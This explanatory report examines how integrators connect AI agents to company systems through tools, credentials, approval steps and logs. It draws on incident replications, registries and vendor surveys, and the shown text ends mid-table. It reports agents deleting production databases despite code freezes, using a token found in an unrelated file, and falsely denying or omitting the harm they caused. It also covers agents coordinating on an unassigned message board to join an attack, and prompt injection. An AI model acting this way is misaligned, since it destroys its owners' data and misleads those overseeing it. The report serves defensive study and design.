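# Where oversight fails when AI agents are connected to enterprise systems

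## How an AI agent is connected to company systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. Unlike a chatbot, which can draft a reply to a supplier but leaves a person to send it, an agent with a mail tool can send the reply itself, and with a payment tool it can also pay the bill. The system usually takes in instructions, gathers more context from other resources, processes what comes back, may take some action and returns a response, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

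The integrator connects the model to the systems of the client, the organisation where the agent will work. The integrator may be a consultant, a vendor's engineer or an internal team at the client, and their job is to install the tools, issue the credentials, decide which actions need a person's approval and turn on the records. Any setting they leave alone stays at its default. Two clients can run the same model and carry very different risks. For example, an agent that misreads an invoice may only write a wrong summary if all it can do is read invoices, but it can lose the client money if it is also allowed to pay them.

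### Who does the work in 2026

Some companies use their own staff to connect agents to their systems, and others hire a consultancy. AI vendors now also send their own engineers, known as "forward-deployed engineers", who work inside the client's organisation, write code there and stay through the implementation. TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer* traces the role to Palantir, a data-analysis company that placed engineers with government and intelligence agencies in the early to mid-2010s. Postings for the job rose by more than 700% in a year, according to a Business Insider analysis cited by TechTarget.

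The largest vendors have invested heavily in this work. In May OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a majority-owned business with more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 partners, including the consultancies McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini. At the same time, it agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A typical engagement starts with identifying where AI would be useful and choosing a few workflows. The engineers then build and deploy the system, "connecting OpenAI models to the customer's data, tools, controls, and business processes". In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, which would bring its number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

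In December 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff are to receive training on Anthropic's model, Claude (Anthropic, 2025). They include what Accenture calls "reinvention deployed engineers", who help embed Claude in clients' environments.

These companies market fast deployment. Singh's *Accelerating Agentforce Deployments* reports that forward deployed engineers at the software company Salesforce have cut deployments from six months to a few weeks. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement specifies what access an agent should start with or which of its actions should wait for a person's approval. Constellation Research's *Forward deployed engineers* is more critical of the trend, arguing that the engineers are needed because the products are immature, and that they can hide incomplete tooling and unstable interfaces.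 If so, much of a deployment depends on the engineer's custom work, and knowledge of that work leaves with the engineer unless the client's staff have learned it. TechTarget recommends letting vendors' engineers start complex deployments while the client builds an internal team, and making the handover of knowledge a formal requirement. Contracts and law determine who is responsible for a bad setting afterwards.

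### An invented example

In this invented example, suppliers e-mail their invoices to a manufacturer. The manufacturer's accounts-payable agent reads the supplier mailbox, checks each invoice against the purchase order (the record of what the manufacturer ordered and at what price) and prepares the payment. Each payment then waits in a queue for a person to approve it. The queue receives 200 requests a day, so a clerk who did nothing else for eight hours would have two minutes and 24 seconds for each.

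Real products come close to the invented agent. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that watches an inbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the vendor and drafts purchase documents. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* calls the people who review those drafts "agent supervisors". The invented agent goes one step further, from the purchase document to the payment.

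National security agencies have worried about much the same setup. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts to reduce friction. The organisation reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An intruder later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice rules out the manufacturer's agent, though vendors already sell similar ones.

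### From the instruction to the choice of a tool

The finance manager has instructed the agent to check every invoice that arrives against its purchase order and, if the two agree, prepare the payment. On Monday a supplier e-mails an invoice for €8,400 worth of steel brackets, and the e-mail starts a run.

By this point the integrator has chosen two settings: the trigger, which is the condition on which the agent starts work, and whose words count as instructions. Another scenario in the joint guidance shows why the second setting matters. An organisation has an agent that installs software patches and gives it broad write access across the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs regardless of who asks.

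The difficulty is worse for the accounts-payable agent because anyone who knows the e-mail address can send it text. A prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. The manufacturer wants the agent to read suppliers' e-mails but take orders only from the finance manager, and the model receives both the e-mails and the manager's orders as text.

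Next, the model needs a list of the tools it can use. Many agents get this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools offered by other programs, known as MCP servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's July 2026 revision, describes the exchange. The program that runs the agent requests a server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name, description and schema, a formal definition of its inputs. (The specification calls the program on the agent's side the "client", which has nothing to do with the client company.) The model picks a tool, the program sends the call with the inputs, and the server does the work and returns a result for the model to read. The bracket invoice requires at least three calls, one to read the message, one to look up the purchase order and one to create the payment.

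At this step, the integrator controls the list of tools the model sees. A finance server might offer forty tools when the task needs only three, and the model can pick any tool on the list. A server may tailor the list to the caller's authorisation, so an agent with narrow rights sees fewer tools.

The model in an AI agent only proposes actions. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, divides each turn of the agent's loop into stages: the agent observes its environment, retrieves what is relevant from memory, proposes an action, checks the proposal, executes it and updates its memory. Ordinary software sits between the proposal and the execution and can block the action. Xu recommends that this software apply stricter checks to riskier actions. A read-only query can run with few checks, while an irreversible action, such as a payment, should trigger further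 verification or wait for human approval.

### The credential

The purchasing and payment systems should accept requests only from authorized programs, so they require a token, a digital credential that lets its holder act in a system. Every token has a scope, the set of resources and actions it allows.

MCP bases its authorisation method on OAuth, an established standard for granting one program limited access to another. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes roughly the following exchange. The agent's program calls the payment server without a token, and the server rejects the call and should list the scopes it requires. The program takes that list to an authorisation server, which consults the user if necessary and issues a token. The program attaches the token to every later call, and the payment server must check each time that the token was meant for it and not for another system.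 If a later call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server rejects it and lists what is missing, and the program can request a wider token.

The integrator decides whether to require a token at all and, if so, what scope it has and how long it lasts. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and it remains optional in the July 2026 revision, according to WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software.

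Scopes should be chosen by the rule of least privilege, which gives an account only the access its task needs. The invented agent needs to read one mailbox, read purchase orders and create payments. It does not need to change a supplier's bank details. These limits are easy to specify for such a regular task, but much harder for an agent whose task is less defined. Booth and colleagues ask the industry, as an open question, how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. Under the protocol, if the server names no scopes in its refusal, the program should request every scope on the server's published list. The rationale in the specification is that the list should contain only the minimum needed for basic functions. Least privilege then depends on whoever wrote the list, and that person may know nothing about the manufacturer.

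### Its own account or a person's

The integrator also decides whose account a token belongs to. Microsoft, whose Entra software manages accounts for many companies, distinguishes assistive agents from autonomous ones. An assistive agent works on demand for a signed-in user, using permissions that user has delegated. An autonomous agent runs in the background under its own identity, with permissions an administrator has given it directly.

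If a clerk at the manufacturer asks the agent in a chat window whether the bracket supplier has been paid, delegated access lets the agent look up only what the clerk could. The same agent working for the finance director could reach nearly everything in finance, because its access depends on the user's own rights. Nobody is signed in during the overnight run, so the agent needs its own account, which the integrator can limit to what the task requires. The risk then is that someone with few rights may get the agent to do things they couldn't do themselves, a pattern that security engineers call the "confused deputy".

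In practice, people often just give the agent an employee's own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments on the concept paper, calls this a common pattern and objects that it destroys accountability, because the receiving systems cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. Microsoft also advises against ordinary user accounts for agents, partly because sign-in rules written for humans don't work properly for software. For systems that require a user account, such as mailboxes, Microsoft offers a special one that pairs one-to-one with the agent's identity.

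The invented agent has its own account with a mailbox attached in this way. The manufacturer's head of accounts payable is the agent's sponsor, Microsoft's term for the person who is responsible for an agent on the business side and decides whether to keep it. A separate owner in the IT department manages the configuration.

### Approval, effect and log entry

The invoice and the purchase order agree, and the model proposes a payment of €8,400. The run then stops at an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person to allow an action. The Model Context Protocol recommends such a step: there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and the protocol prescribes no particular way for people and agents to interact, so a deployment that never asks anybody can still conform. The integrator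 decides whether to require approval, and the choice can be a single setting. In a developer guide from OpenAI, for example, calls to outside tools either run automatically or need explicit approval.

At the manufacturer, the agent reads mail and looks up orders automatically, but payments wait for approval. The integrator also decides who may approve and what that person sees. The protocol recommends showing the inputs of a call before it is sent. For a payment, these would be the supplier, the amount and the destination account, and a clerk who sees only "Approve payment?" without them has little basis for a decision.

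Once the clerk approves, the call goes through and the payment system creates the payment. The effect of the call is also configurable. It might release the money at once or, as in the invented system, add the payment to that evening's bank run, which leaves a few hours for someone to cancel it. The server can also refuse amounts above a ceiling. MCP servers must in any case validate their inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and these checks work the same way whatever the model has read or concluded.

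The last step is an entry in the audit log, which records who did what, when and under whose authority, and is kept outside the agent's control. The integrator decides which events are logged, where the log is stored and how long the client keeps it. MCP again only recommends that the program on the agent's side log its use of tools, and the agent may be able to reach a log stored there. What the log shows also depends on which account the agent uses. When an agent signs in with an agent identity, Microsoft records the activity as an AI agent's. If the manufacturer had lent its agent a clerk's login, Monday's entry would show the clerk making a payment that the clerk had only approved, or had never seen.

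Even an agent with its own account can leave a misleading trail. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, the intruder acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the log looks legitimate and the intrusion is detected late. Booth and colleagues ask how agents might log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof form, and how to tie each action to the human who authorised it. In the brackets example, a decent log would show that the agent created a payment of €8,400 at 14:07 under the finance manager's standing instruction, and that a named clerk allowed it. It would show whether the clerk opened the invoice first only if the integrator had thought to record that.

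## What incident records and replications show about causes

Public incident reports tend to describe the damage in detail but hardly explain the cause, so it is difficult to learn from them which of an integrator's settings matter most. A deleted database may result from a model error, an account with too much access or a badly worded task, and each needs a different fix.

### The Replit deletion

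In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Fortune reported that the agent still deleted the live database, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the data, would not work. He then recovered the data by hand.

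The freeze seems to have existed only as an instruction, which the agent can be read as having disobeyed. The agent had working credentials for the production database, which was used for both development and the live site, and no software blocked its commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced three changes to the product around the model: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

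Was the shared database really the cause, or would this agent have done damage anyway? News coverage cannot settle that.

### Rebuilding an incident next to a control

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) test such explanations in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. Using their framework, ROGUE-AI, they rebuild a reported incident offline in two versions and run agents on both. One version contains the cause named in the report, called the hazard. The other, the matched control, has the same task and surroundings but not the hazard. If agents do the same damage in both, the reported cause is wrong.

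Each report becomes a claim with five parts: a task T, an environment E, a hazard H in that environment, an action a* that the agent takes and the harm h that follows. For a model M, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities of harm:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The "do" means the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, instead of comparing cases where it happened to be present or absent. They estimate each probability by running the model several times and counting the sessions that end in harm.

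In the Replit version, the agent works on an isolated copy of a software project under a code freeze. A user reports a broken search function in a demo application (T). The project's tests use the production database (H), which the documentation mentions. If the agent runs the tests to check its repair (a*), as most careful programmers would, it deletes 1,206 production records (h). In the control, the tests use a temporary database and do no damage.

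Ordinary code inspects the database after each session to decide whether harm occurred. It does not use the agent's own account, which can be unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

The models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports Masad's diagnosis. But the danger depended on the model. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, deleted nothing in 60 further sessions, and two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, stopped to ask for permission because of the freeze. Deletion through the tests also looks like a reconstruction, since Fortune's account mentions unauthorised commands but no test run.

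### Accidents and attacks

Wang and colleagues started with 253 reports of incidents first made public between January 2025 and October 2026. AI agents did most of the searching and checked each report against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 records, and two more contradicted their sources. In one of the two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

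A total of 199 incidents were eligible because a source confirmed the report, an action chosen by the agent caused the harm, and the incident could be reproduced without training a model. Grouped by type of evidence, they include 72 incidents in which someone suffered real harm, 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on a product, 28 incidents from AI vendors' own evaluations, and 10 attack campaigns from threat reports.

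The demonstrations and the real harms mostly had different causes. Prompt injection was used in 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only two of the 72 cases of real harm. In 62 of the real cases there was no attacker, and the agent was doing its task when it ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a production path in a configuration file or an amount in the wrong unit. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

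Across all 199 incidents, prompt injection is the largest cause, with 82. Among the 72 real harms, the ranking is quite different:

- In 23 cases the agent hit the wrong target, meaning the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount. The accounts-payable agent would do this if it paid the right sum to the wrong supplier.
- In 21 cases the cause was unchecked authority: the agent did roughly what someone had asked, but took a drastic step that a human process would have limited or held for confirmation. A payment of any size without a ceiling would belong here.
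- In 10 cases the agent overreached, for example by leaving its assigned scope to reach its goal.
- In 7 cases it broke an explicit rule from its user, such as a code freeze.

These labels are less certain than the counts make them look. Two AI models assigned them, and a third settled disagreements. When the third model labelled the 72 cases afresh, it agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker, but in only 55 on the cause. Unchecked authority is also a leftover category, which the labellers could use only where no other cause applied. Still, many labels would have to change for attackers to top the list.

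### Harm with and without the hazard

The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models on them, three times in each condition. The table gives the share of sessions that ended in harm. The last three columns count only sessions with the hazard present. A "malicious component" is a tool, add-on or package that was hostile from the start or changed after approval.

| Model | Hazard present | Hazard absent | No attacker (48 replications) | Prompt injection (43) | Malicious component (13) |
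|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% | 67% |

The main result is the difference between the first two columns. Agents rarely did this kind of damage when the hazard was absent, so the reports were mostly right about what made the harm possible.

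In the study, accidents caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models. But when malicious components are also counted, the replications with an attacker caused more harm than those without one for three of the five models. An agent that ignores a suspicious e-mail may still follow the setup steps of a tool that its user asked it to install.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but that figure includes follow-up tests. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused the harm in 57 replications. Of the other 51, older or weaker models reproduced 23 without changes, and 16 more reproduced after changes such as adding turns or restoring a product detail missing from the rebuild. This suggests that the five models no longer make a fair number of the reported mistakes, at least in that form. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions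 on the 63 replications it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five on the same set.

The replications are also uncertain. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed for only six of them on whether the incident recurred. Seven of the 108 replications had no control that differed from the incident only in the hazard. The replications run in simulated environments, so their percentages are not failure rates for any product.

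### Why the agents took the harmful step

Differences between the replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models explain only 2%. This is fairly good news for integrators, because the environment is the part they can change.

To find out what in the environment affected the rate of harm, Wang and colleagues took the replications that each model failed most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions, and changed one thing at a time. Harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions when they restated the user's rule, and in 67% to 100% when they added a safe way to do the task. When the task also named that safe way, harm fell to between 17% and 60%. The most effective text was a warning, placed after each tool output, that named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database. With this warning,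 Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, although the other models still did so in up to 62%. A neutral note of the same length had almost no effect.

It seems that the agents usually had the relevant facts in front of them or close by but did not connect them to the next step. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a tool output had already shown the hazard. The agent's text did not name it as a hazard before the harmful action in any of the 164 sessions. In 42 of the 208 harmful sessions examined step by step, the model repeated the harm despite a warning right before the action. These 42 sessions were mostly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

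People can only warn about hazards they know about. An integrator who knows that the tests share the production database can give the tests a separate database instead of writing a warning.

A replication with many agents gives a further example of a written rule failing where a changed configuration worked. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations coordinated on a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, the decision to use the board. They ran 70 agents, half of which could not finish their task because a note told them that their decryption key had gone to another agent. When a line in the configuration listed the board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only copy of a data source instead, none of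 the 70 agents posted. In another run the team forbade messages to other workers, and 39 of 50 stuck agents posted anyway. (That run also contained a sentence about scoring, so the two rates are not directly comparable.)

### Which defences worked

The team also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. The table gives total results across the five models.

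| Defence | What it consists of | Harmful sessions | Worst single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | A rule in the prompt, marks around untrusted text or a second model watching the actions | 26 of 198 | 11 of 39 |
| Checks at the tool | Lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials, spending caps | 26 of 730 | 7 of 144 |
| Confirmation | A simulated user approves or refuses the action | 0 of 135 | 0 of 27 |
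| Data-flow tracking | Software follows where data came from and where it may go | 0 of 141 | 0 of 27 |

Each defence was tested on a different set of replications, so the ranking is rough. The weak results for instructions as a defence came almost entirely from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two models that follow untrusted text most readily. Checks based only on the form of an action can miss the same action in another form.

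The perfect score for confirmation may overstate how well it works in practice. The simulated user never tired and always approved only the actions that the task had asked for. The manufacturer's clerk, who gets 200 requests a day, may be less consistent.

Confirmation may also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, though only one of the five models showed this. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defence and 7 of 27 (26%) with confirmation, probably because the agent waited for an answer or the user refused a step that the task needed. With data-flow tracking it completed 18 of 27 (67%). The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a defence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, went from 134 of 234 (57%) to 22 of 27 (81%). The two groups had different tasks, so these results don't show that confirmation helps agents finish,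 but they do make it hard to argue that approval steps always reduce completion.

A single setting can greatly affect how well a defence works. The supplier of a tool can change its description after the client has approved it. A changed tool caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when approval was tied to the tool's name, but in 0 of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the description. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes whenever the text does. Software compared the hash at every call, so the defence did not depend on a model noticing the change.

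### Why registries cannot give failure rates

ROGUE-AI covers 199 incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger collections, catalogues 487 events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. The researchers gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged the duplicates. Each record needs a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. They disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells agent security products.

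The registry contains 92 failures without an adversary, and 87 of them caused real harm. It also contains 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures, in which the finder of a flaw reports it. Only five of these involved real harm. This fits the ROGUE-AI finding that demonstrated attacks and incidents that cause actual damage are different sets of events.

The two collections differ, however, on whether most real harm involves an attacker. In ROGUE-AI, 62 of 72 cases had no attacker. The closest match in the registry is the group of 81 records in which a generative AI system acted and did real harm. Only 34 of those had no adversary, while 44 were attacks in the wild. Inclusion rules probably account for much of the gap. ROGUE-AI leaves out agents with malicious owners and puts attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, while the registry goes back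 further and counts misuse as one of its categories.

Neither collection can show how often agents fail, either. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of agents in use or tasks attempted, or a similar total, and nobody reports the millions of uneventful runs. The failure counts are also skewed. A single independent research site supplied the largest block of records in the registry, and companies with good disclosure programmes look worse than companies that keep quiet. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, the same as a single lost mailbox. Among records where a generative system acted, the share involving real harm rises from 24% to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded.

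The harm rates in this registry are not good evidence that approval steps prevent harm. Real harm appears in 8% of the records on agents that needed approval for their actions and in 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. However, 23 of the 25 records on agents that needed approval are disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm whatever the agent's settings. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to draw any conclusion about autonomy from the comparison.

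The incident records largely lack the information an integrator would want most. Sources give no outcome for the controls in 390 of the 487 records, so most records don't show whether an approval step or a limit existed and failed. The level of tool access is unknown in all 487.

For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) screened two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 cases in which the interaction between a deployed agent and a person broke down. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots. They sorted the cases into 12 kinds of failure and noted whether the person took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or mostly delegated, approved and observed (high autonomy). They wanted to make finer distinctions, but here too, incident reports seldom recorded approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions consistently enough.

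All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. How far the harm spread and whether anyone could stop or undo it varied with autonomy and, by their account, depend heavily on how the integrator deploys the agent. In one of their examples, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame and points to misconfigured access controls. The dispute hardly matters to an integrator, because both explanations point to the agent's access permissions.

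### How little of this concerns enterprise agents

Of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents, 67 involved coding agents and only 17 involved enterprise agents. Fifteen of those 17 were prompt injections. The other two were a case of unchecked authority and a case of fabrication, in which an agent stated something false and someone relied on it. Coding agents were involved in 21 of the 25 wrong-target incidents, so the lesson about wrong targets comes mostly from programming.

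There are reasons to doubt that it carries over. A coding agent often works in a command line, where one mistaken line can delete a directory or a database. The accounts-payable agent has three or four tools and no command that deletes anything, but it reads much more e-mail from strangers than most coding agents do. The most similar agents in the catalogue are perhaps the payment and trading agents. Their ten incidents, too few to rank the causes, include four prompt injections, four cases of unchecked authority, one wrong target and one case where someone persuaded the agent to take the action.

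The 15 prompt injections are also weaker evidence than they look. Most must be researchers' demonstrations, because 76 of all 82 prompt injections in the catalogue are. When Wang, Alam and their colleagues rebuilt twelve demonstrated exploits on shipped products, the five models caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions, although the injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. Five of the eight exploits that the team later reran still worked on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. A company that runs an older model to save money may therefore face a risk that newer models mostly avoid, at least from attacks that are already public.

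Incident records contain almost no accidents involving enterprise agents, though such accidents may happen without being reported. Users notice when a website is deleted, and a developer who loses a database may complain online. But if an agent pays an invoice twice, the finance department will probably correct the books and tell nobody.

### What companies say about their own agents

Surveys can in principle reach these unreported cases, and there were many surveys in 2026. Vendors paid for or published every survey discussed here, and they sell products for the problems that the surveys found.

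The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates prepared a survey for Cequence Security, whose products protect applications and agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the main results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, ran at least four surveys for the vendors Zenity, Token Security, Aembit and Strata Identity. Each vendor financed its survey and helped write the questions, while the alliance's analysts handled the data. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of people responsible for Microsoft 365 by Syskit, which sells governance software. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), a Help Net Security article of 22 October, reports the survey with the largest sample. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*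 (Lagonsin, 2026) identifies the security vendor Illumio as that survey's publisher.

| Vendor | Who answered | What the question covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more staff | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% yes |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% yes |
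| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% yes |
| Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | Agents often get more access than they need | 74% agree |
| Syskit | 327 Microsoft 365 decision-makers at US and UK organisations with 500 or more staff | An incident due to Microsoft 365 misconfiguration or excessive access in two years | 90% yes or suspected |
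| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% yes |

The incident figures make headlines, but they are the least useful. Cequence's 65% combines 29% who reported a measurable impact with 36% who caught a near miss, according to TechInformed. Catching a near miss arguably shows that oversight worked. The sample also includes companies that were only evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Syskit's 90% is not about agents, and only 39% of its respondents had confirmed an incident. Illumio's figure combines warning signs with actual security problems.

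The phrase "outside its scope" can cover even mild breaches. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest vendors but e-mails one of them for a quote. In the same survey, 53% said that their agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes" and 8% said never. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), quotes Zenity's chief executive describing scope violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which overstates the frequency that the 53% reported.

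The survey results also conflict. The same alliance asked nearly the same thing in Zenity's survey, in September and November 2025, and in Token Security's, in January 2026, yet the share reporting an incident rose from 47% to 65%. Agents may have spread in those months, but samples and wording could easily account for the difference. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents to the Aembit survey could not "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, yet 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or initiator. Since 18% of the respondents' organisations used no agents, some of the 74% who think that agents often get too much access may never have set one up.

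Answers about a company's own practices are somewhat more credible, because an IT leader gains little by admitting that basic controls are missing, although a security team that wants a bigger budget might. In the EMA survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. Just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what one agent had done over the previous 30 days. Among Syskit's respondents, 91% were confident that they could see which agents were active and what they could reach, but 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. Only 43% had finished a thorough review of permissions before switching on AI tools. Similarly, in Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data, but 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

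The direction is the same in all three surveys, but the exact percentages are less reliable. On credentials, for example, Baron found that 43% of organisations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% ran them under a human user's identity. In EMA's survey, only 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials. Baron's respondents could choose several answers and described what happens in practice, whereas EMA seems to have asked mainly about what the company requires. Another 32.2% of EMA's respondents required a separate identity for each agent but did not consistently enforce it, so the true share of EMA's respondents whose agents share or inherit credentials is surely higher than 3%.

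When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of Token Security's respondents require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). Only about a quarter of Illumio's respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any control. Yet 70% of Illumio's respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

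Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made a new agent useful, so companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has an interest in saying so, but the EMA survey is consistent with his claim. About 30% of the respondents' agent projects had stalled or ended, and many of those agents still had their credentials and access to production systems.

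## Credentials and permissions

AI agents often have more access than they need because integrators connect them with existing credentials instead of taking the time to create and test narrower ones. Since the existing credentials work, nothing looks wrong until an agent does something its task didn't call for.

Reused tokens are the simplest case. A system that receives a token checks its scope but not why it was created, so a token made for one small job also works for anything else its scope allows. An agent that can read the files on a developer's computer can use any credentials stored in them, even if nobody gave it those credentials. Its actual access therefore includes everything they allow, whatever the integrator intended.

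A shared service account is an account that several programs use and no single person owns. Its permissions must cover what every program on it needs, so each program also gets the permissions meant for the others. Many organisations in the Aembit survey ran agents on such accounts.

Some integrators connect the agent with their own login. They tend to have administrator rights, so the agent gets those rights too. This also ties the agent to one employee, which causes trouble when that person changes jobs. At Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and databases, teams run shared automation on workspace tokens. Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) states that until November only the person who had created such a token could see or revoke it. Administrators can now do both.

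A single credential may also give access to both the test system and the live one, as at Replit. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident, which happened while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real. Instead of removing duplicates, it erased the live site and a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff.

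### The PocketOS deletion

Two published accounts describe what happened when a token was reused at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. One is by the founder of PocketOS, the customer (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The other gives the side of Railway, which hosted the database (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

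On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential that did not match and, instead of stopping to ask, set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage on which Railway keeps a database.

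The agent needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where a service can be reached. The agent used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway commands. The token was valid, so the API deleted the volume, which held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

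Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, and its chief executive replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

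Railway offers four levels of access, according to Abdelwahab and Railway's *Public API*. A workspace is a team's shared area, and an environment is one copy of a project, such as staging or production.

| Level | What the credential reaches | Intended use |
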